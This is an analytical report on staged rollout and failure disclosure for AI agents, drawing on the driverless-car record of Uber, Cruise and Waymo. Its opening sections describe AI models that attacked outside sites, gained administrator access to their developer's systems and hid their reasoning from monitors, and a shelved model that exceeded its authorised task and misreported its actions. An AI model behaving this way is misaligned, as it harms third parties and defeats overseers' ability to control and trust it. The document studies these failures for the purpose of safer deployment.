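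A true statement can also leave out facts that people would want when deciding whether to trust a model. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, it said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The technical report later disclosed that a different model from the same family had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

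### Repairing the fault

A quick patch gets customers their agent back, but it may fix only the symptom, as OpenAI's early July repairs did. The company's August plan went much further and included stronger isolation for tests, more training against misbehaviour, automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, and clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and safeguards in its customer products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so we would expect the monitoring to do well on it. A fairer test would use failures the engineers had never seen.

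One of the repairs may already be weakening. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing the plan. The company's own evaluations had found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

### Deciding when to return

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By that definition, the length of the pause matters less than what OpenAI had to establish before ending it. The August plan promises thresholds for intervening in training but doesn't give them.

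OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is better evidence of restraint. The model was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). An agent that spends people's money needs to do both.

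OpenAI gave up a major launch before any customer had complained, which is how a stage gate should work. But requiring a new model to do at least as well as its predecessor is a weak standard if the predecessor was already harder to monitor. It prevents decline without showing that either model is safe enough.

### How much trust an apology restores

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

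The recovery came mostly from better ratings of the robot's communication. Ratings of its competence recovered partially, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. This is discouraging for companies deploying AI agents, because customers have to trust an agent to work alone. The study compared the same people before and after the apology, so some trust might have returned without it.

Showing that the problem has been fixed may restore more trust. In a 2006 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, people whose partner had let them down in a game for money regained their trust after a run of trustworthy behaviour. A promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same good behaviour. Explaining a serious error and fixing it also helped in the tangram experiment.

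The experiments don't justify reducing the provisional L of 0.28 by two fifths, to about 0.17, for a company that apologises. They measured trust within minutes, among people who stayed to see what happened next. After a public failure, many customers leave and never see the repaired agent. Others hear the apology from a company spokesperson, alongside criticism from rivals and politicians. Two fifths is therefore probably close to the largest reduction an apology alone could achieve. The finding about deception seems more likely to hold after a public failure, because a customer who has been misled has good reason to doubt later reassurances.

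### Whether to report small failures

A company that finds a minor failure nobody else has noticed may be tempted to keep quiet. Suppose that reporting it would cost 1% of later value, while getting caught hiding it would cost 8%. Concealment is then the worse choice if the chance of discovery is above 12.5%. If 50 employees know and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of discovery is

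1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

If only five employees know, it is about 5%, and hiding the failure pays on average.

The risk is greater for a company with several secrets, because one discovery makes people look for others. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within days of the Reuters story about the wiki, outside researchers had found signs of OpenAI's agents on at least 12 more sites. Cruise's incomplete account of a driverless-car accident also worsened the damage from the accident.

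Reporting a failure can also hurt the company that reports it, as Sanofi found with Dengvaxia. A company can reduce the harm by publishing failures on a regular schedule, so that a single minor error is less newsworthy. The polls after OpenAI's September disclosures showed no lasting fall in Americans' opinion of AI, though they can't show how much the disclosures hurt OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's reporting framework of 16 September sets deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Employees who think an incident should be made public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track. This is a weakness, because those are the cases outsiders are most likely to reveal before OpenAI does.

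### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the category of harm. These reports go to authorities, not to the public, as TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages also doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, but would not say when.

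US reporting requirements are narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defines these mainly as incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover OpenAI's incidents.

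For an agent that handles email, older privacy law may matter more. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company that leaks personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must tell them too.

These duties remove the choice of whether to report serious failures in Europe, but barely change it for small ones. In the example with five employees, a fine would have to be about 12% of later value to make reporting worthwhile. Inspections or whistleblower protection could do the same by raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 13%. A duty that covered minor failures would also help honest companies, because a company that reports alone looks worse than rivals that report nothing.

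### Conditions for relaunch

The company should publish its conditions for relaunch before it knows whether the repaired agent meets them. For the email and purchasing agent, these might be reasonable:

- Engineers can reproduce the original failure, and the repaired agent passes the same test.
- People who did not design the repair have tried variations on the failure.
- The company has searched its logs for earlier cases and told everyone affected.
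- Staff have timed the switch that turns off the faulty permission.
- Whoever has the power to stop the rollout has approved the return.

Suppose the company is 80% sure that a repair to the purchasing system has worked. If it hasn't, the fault will still occur about once in 10,000 purchases and will cause a second public failure after a full relaunch. With an L of 0.28, the expected loss from relaunching immediately is 0.2 × 0.28, or 5.6% of later value.

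The company could instead return to stage 3 and wait about 15 weeks for 30,000 clean purchases. At a 10% discount rate, this delay reduces the value of all later deployment by about 2.7%. If a failure in the small group does a tenth of the usual damage, the remaining risk adds about 0.8%, for a total loss of 3.5%. Returning to stage 3 is therefore better than relaunching at once.

Replaying the failure could reduce the expected loss further. If the original agent failed 30% of the time when testers recreated the circumstances, an agent with the same fault would have only a 3% chance of passing ten replays. Passing all ten would take days and reduce the expected loss to about 0.2%. It would show only that this particular fault was gone, so replays are a poor substitute for stage 3 if the repair changed much else.

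How far back to go depends on what the company has learned about the fault.

| What the company has found | Where the agent should restart |
|---|---|
| A fault in one permission | The stage that introduced that permission, with the original number of users |
| A fault in the model | Stage 1 tests, then stage 2 limits |
| A fault that outsiders noticed first | One stage earlier than the fault alone would require, because monitoring missed it |
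| No clear cause | Drafts only, until engineers can reproduce the failure |

If the same fault returns after a relaunch, the company should start with less than 80% confidence in the next repair, because its engineers thought they had fixed the problem and were wrong. It should go back to stage 1 and have someone else investigate the cause.

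## Whether staging worked for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest test so far of whether a staged rollout improves safety and adoption. Like an AI agent, a driverless car acts without a person approving each step, and its mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it. Three American companies, Uber, Cruise and Waymo, deployed similar technology on public roads at different paces, and enough time has passed to see the results.

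### Uber in Tempe

Uber began developing driverless cars in 2015, six years after Google started the project that became Waymo. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake, but was looking at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that came with the car. Some months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to notice when the operator looked away.

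After the crash, Uber stopped testing, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed on a smaller scale in Pittsburgh that December, then sold the programme to another developer, Aurora, two years later. The crash was only one reason for the sale. The programme was also losing a great deal of money, and the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's rides. Uber had kept the cars at the testing stage, with a person in every one, but this did not prevent a failure that made news around the world.

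### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. Its total driverless mileage grew from 1 million in February 2023 to about 5 million by that autumn. In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours, although city officials had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

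On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's early public statements left out the dragging. Its staff showed regulators a video of the crash, but connection problems interrupted some showings, and the staff did not mention what viewers had missed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

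### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, which began as a Google project, started very slowly. Its test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, according to *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Members of the public began riding in the cars near Phoenix in April 2017. Three and a half years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to everyone there.

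Waymo's later stages were much shorter. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company admitted people in Dallas from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders. Driverless tests on the city's freeways were to be the last step before Waymo offered those routes to the public. In San Diego and Tampa, the waiting-list stage took six weeks. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually letting people in, and Waymo opened both cities to everyone on 14 October.

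Shorter stages are reasonable if how the cars drive in one city is good evidence of how they will drive in the next, but hard to justify if each city has its own hazards, since six weeks is too short to find the rare ones.

By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 13 to 15 American cities, depending on how reporters counted, and its fleet had grown to 4,488 cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Bloomberg estimates reproduced in September put more than 1,200 of its cars in the San Francisco area and about 100 in Dallas (Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

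### Waymo's crash record

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. The insurance figures below come from the same paper. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of the studies that have compared parts of this record with human drivers, both by Kusano and colleagues.

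| Miles covered | What the researchers counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% |

Kusano and colleagues later extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

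Waymo employees wrote or helped to write these studies. The injury figures also make the cars look slightly safer than they are, because nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger who could be hurt. Empty cars can still damage other vehicles, however, so this can't explain the drop in property-damage claims. An advantage this large, in both crash reports and insurance claims, is very unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

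### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo has nevertheless had repeated failures, some of them after it thought it had fixed the problem.

| Date | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | New software by 17 November, then a recall |
| May and June 2026 | Cars drove into closed freeway work zones | Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars |
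| 5 November | Three cars entered another closed work zone | California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic | This incident also contributed to the ban |
| Late November | Cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Two recalls, covering all 4,488 cars |

Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen work-zone incursions, and the company resumed freeway rides later in the year (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The same kind of failure then recurred. Waymo either set its conditions for relaunch too low or tested them in circumstances too unlike real roadworks. Three cars also entered one closure, which shows how copies of the same software can fail together.

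The evidence on school buses is harder to interpret. On 6 November 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began examining whether the 2025 repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). But Waymo's fleet had grown and almost a year had passed since the repair, so it could have halved the rate of incidents per mile even though more incidents came after it than before.

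Staging limited what Waymo lost. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. After California's order, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five but kept driving on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise had lost its entire driverless service. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

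### Public fear of driverless cars

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked drivers about self-driving cars since before the Tempe crash. In 2016, three in four said they were afraid to ride in one, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

| Survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| May 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% |
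| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

Fear of driverless cars had been easing before the Tempe crash (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). After the crash, it rose by ten points (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018), and most of that increase remained a year later (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*). By 2022, fear had fallen below its pre-crash level.

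The largest rise in the table, 13 points, came between 2022 and 2023, when neither Uber nor Cruise had a new disaster. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* pointed to fatal accidents involving automated driving and to Tesla's Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver. People may not distinguish between Autopilot and a driverless taxi. Since the figure can rise this much without a driverless-car scandal, the Tempe crash may not have caused all of the ten-point rise in 2018.

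Drivers' trust in self-driving cars showed no obvious drop after the Cruise crash. The share who would trust one was 9% in 2023, before the crash, and 9% again in 2024. It rose to 13% in 2025, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, but that is still low after more than four years of driverless rides for the public.

Living near the service does not seem to have convinced most people to trust it either. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed doubted that driverless taxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one. A single survey can't show whether residents had become less wary since Waymo arrived.

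AAA's Greg Brannon predicted in 2019 that "hands-on exposure in more controlled, low-risk environments" would help ease fears about driverless cars (Insurance Journal (2019)). AAA had already found that drivers whose cars had driver-assistance features trusted those features more, but people who buy such features may already have trusted them. There is good evidence that many people will ride in a driverless car, but very little that this changes their neighbours' minds. Polling the same people before and after Waymo opens in their city would test whether it does.

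### Whether Cruise's failure slowed Waymo

If people blamed every driverless car for what Cruise had done, Waymo should have suffered after October 2023, because it had the same kind of product on the same streets.

There is little sign that Cruise's crash damaged trust in Waymo. California's DMV suspended only Cruise's permits. In March 2024, five months after the crash, the state let Waymo extend its paid service to Los Angeles, after a brief delay over local governments' objections. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco that June, and its paid rides across all cities grew from about 50,000 a week in May to 150,000 in October.

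Waymo might have grown faster if Cruise had never crashed. It also gained Cruise's customers, which could have hidden some loss of trust. Still, Waymo fared much better than the firms with clean products in the Chinese dairy scandal, which lost about half their export revenue. San Franciscans could see whose name was on the car, and the regulator had a separate file on each company. Cruise's dishonesty probably helped Waymo, because it gave people a reason to blame the company instead of the technology.

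The Tempe crash had a somewhat wider effect. Toyota paused its own tests on public roads, and the AAA survey suggests that fear of all self-driving cars rose. But Waymo still launched a paid service in Arizona nine months after the crash. This evidence makes the earlier guess of a 2% category-wide loss for AI agents more plausible than the guess of 12%, provided outsiders can tell the products apart.

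### The case against waiting

In 2017, before either failure, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared introducing driverless cars early with waiting until they were nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

In the first scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario.

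The result depends on how quickly the cars improve with use. Kalra and Groves assume that developers learn more from more miles in more conditions, so a widely used car becomes safer sooner. Waymo's record only partly supports this. Its injury crash rate was 80% below that of human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles, and the company now claims 82% over a distance many times greater. The cars have since moved on to harder roads, so they may well have improved without widening their lead over human drivers. But they gained their large advantage with very little use, since 200 million miles is less than 0.01% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

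The lives-saved totals also leave out a public backlash. Kalra warned that a reaction against even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt". If a backlash has probability p and destroys a share L of the benefit, early introduction still saves more lives as long as

1.1 million × (1 − p × L) > 580,000,

which means p × L must be below about 0.47. A 50% chance of losing 90% of the benefit would just pass. This assumes that nearly perfect cars would face no backlash at all, so it understates the case for starting early. Uber's and Cruise's failures came nowhere near stopping the industry.

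Kalra and Groves suggested a middle ground rather than releasing cars at the first opportunity. They accepted that a 10% improvement "may be too permissive" given what people expect of machines (The Drive). RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

Their argument against waiting is compatible with starting small, since even in the early scenario driverless cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles. But slower growth prevents fewer injuries. At the average American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 154 injuries over Waymo's first 200 million miles. If Waymo's cars caused 80% fewer, they prevented roughly 120. A fleet that drove ten times as far, equally safely, would have prevented about 1,200.

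### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A rule that allows driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers requires a way to measure their safety. Kalra and Paddock used American crash rates from 2013 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they are safe.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
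| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

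By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had not driven that far by February 2026. At the human rate, a fleet would have about two deaths on average over 200 million miles, and an 11% chance of having none.

By the same method, proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, so a regulator could not have applied the 10% rule to deaths before the cars went on sale, or for decades afterwards. A reduction in injuries is much more practical to test, especially if it is large. Showing a 50% reduction takes about 16 million miles, a tenth of what a 20% reduction requires. Researchers could therefore learn a lot from Waymo's first few million miles, but almost nothing about deaths.

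Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove that driverless cars are safe by test-driving alone. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence arrives. This approach is close to a staged rollout with gates.

### How much credit staging deserves

Of the three companies, Waymo expanded most cautiously and is the only one still running a driverless service. This is weak evidence that caution helped, because if exactly one company was bound to survive and luck alone decided which, it would have been the most cautious one a third of the time.

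Waymo also had more time and money. Its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for years of testing that earned almost nothing, so wealth may explain both why Waymo went slowly and why it survived. Its engineers also built a different system, which might have been safer however quickly it was deployed.

Luck probably mattered as well. By the time of its crash, Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles and Waymo about 7 million. If a human driver knocks a pedestrian under a driverless car once in 10 million miles on average, Cruise had a 39% chance of at least one such accident over its distance, and Waymo had about a 50% chance of having none over its own. So even if the companies had been equally careful, there was about a one-in-five chance that Cruise would have such an accident and Waymo would not. But luck doesn't explain why the car dragged the woman or what Cruise said afterward.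 An honest company might have kept its permits, in which case Cruise's collapse is better evidence about disclosure than about the pace of deployment.

Other companies fit the pattern less well. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without a public disaster, so caution alone does not keep a company in business. Tesla sold driver-assistance software to the public early, with the driver responsible for watching the road, and has kept selling it despite fatal crashes and investigations.

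Waymo's history is more informative, because money and engineering stay roughly the same within one company. The failures in roadworks happened despite staging and continued after Waymo's repairs, but staging let Waymo withdraw one permission and keep the rest of its business. It therefore seems likely that staging helped Waymo survive its failures. How much it reduced them is fairly uncertain, and it remains unproven that staging made the public more trusting.

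### Where AI agents differ

Waymo could not have released its cars to everyone at once because it had to buy vehicles, equip them and prepare for each city. After 17 years, it has about 4,500 cars. Meta's Muse agent had more than 10 million accounts within six weeks. To release an agent as gradually as Waymo released its cars, a developer has to limit access voluntarily, and it can lift those limits quickly.

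No single body licenses AI agents. California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways and still allow it on streets because Waymo needed a permit for both. Banks and card networks could similarly block an agent's payments, but nobody has equivalent power to block its use of email. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic had to withdraw the whole model.

An agent's harms are also harder to count than car crashes. A crash leaves physical damage, and often a police report and an insurance claim, and researchers know roughly how many crashes human drivers have per mile. Nobody keeps similar records of how often people pay the wrong bill or send a private file to the wrong person, so a developer would have to collect that data itself.

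Waymo's failures happened in particular places, so people elsewhere could watch the service before it reached them. An AI agent's users, by contrast, are usually spread across a whole country from the first day. A developer could recover some of the advantage of a local rollout by introducing a new permission, such as purchasing, in a few randomly chosen regions first. If complaints and disputed payments rose only there, the new permission would probably be the cause.
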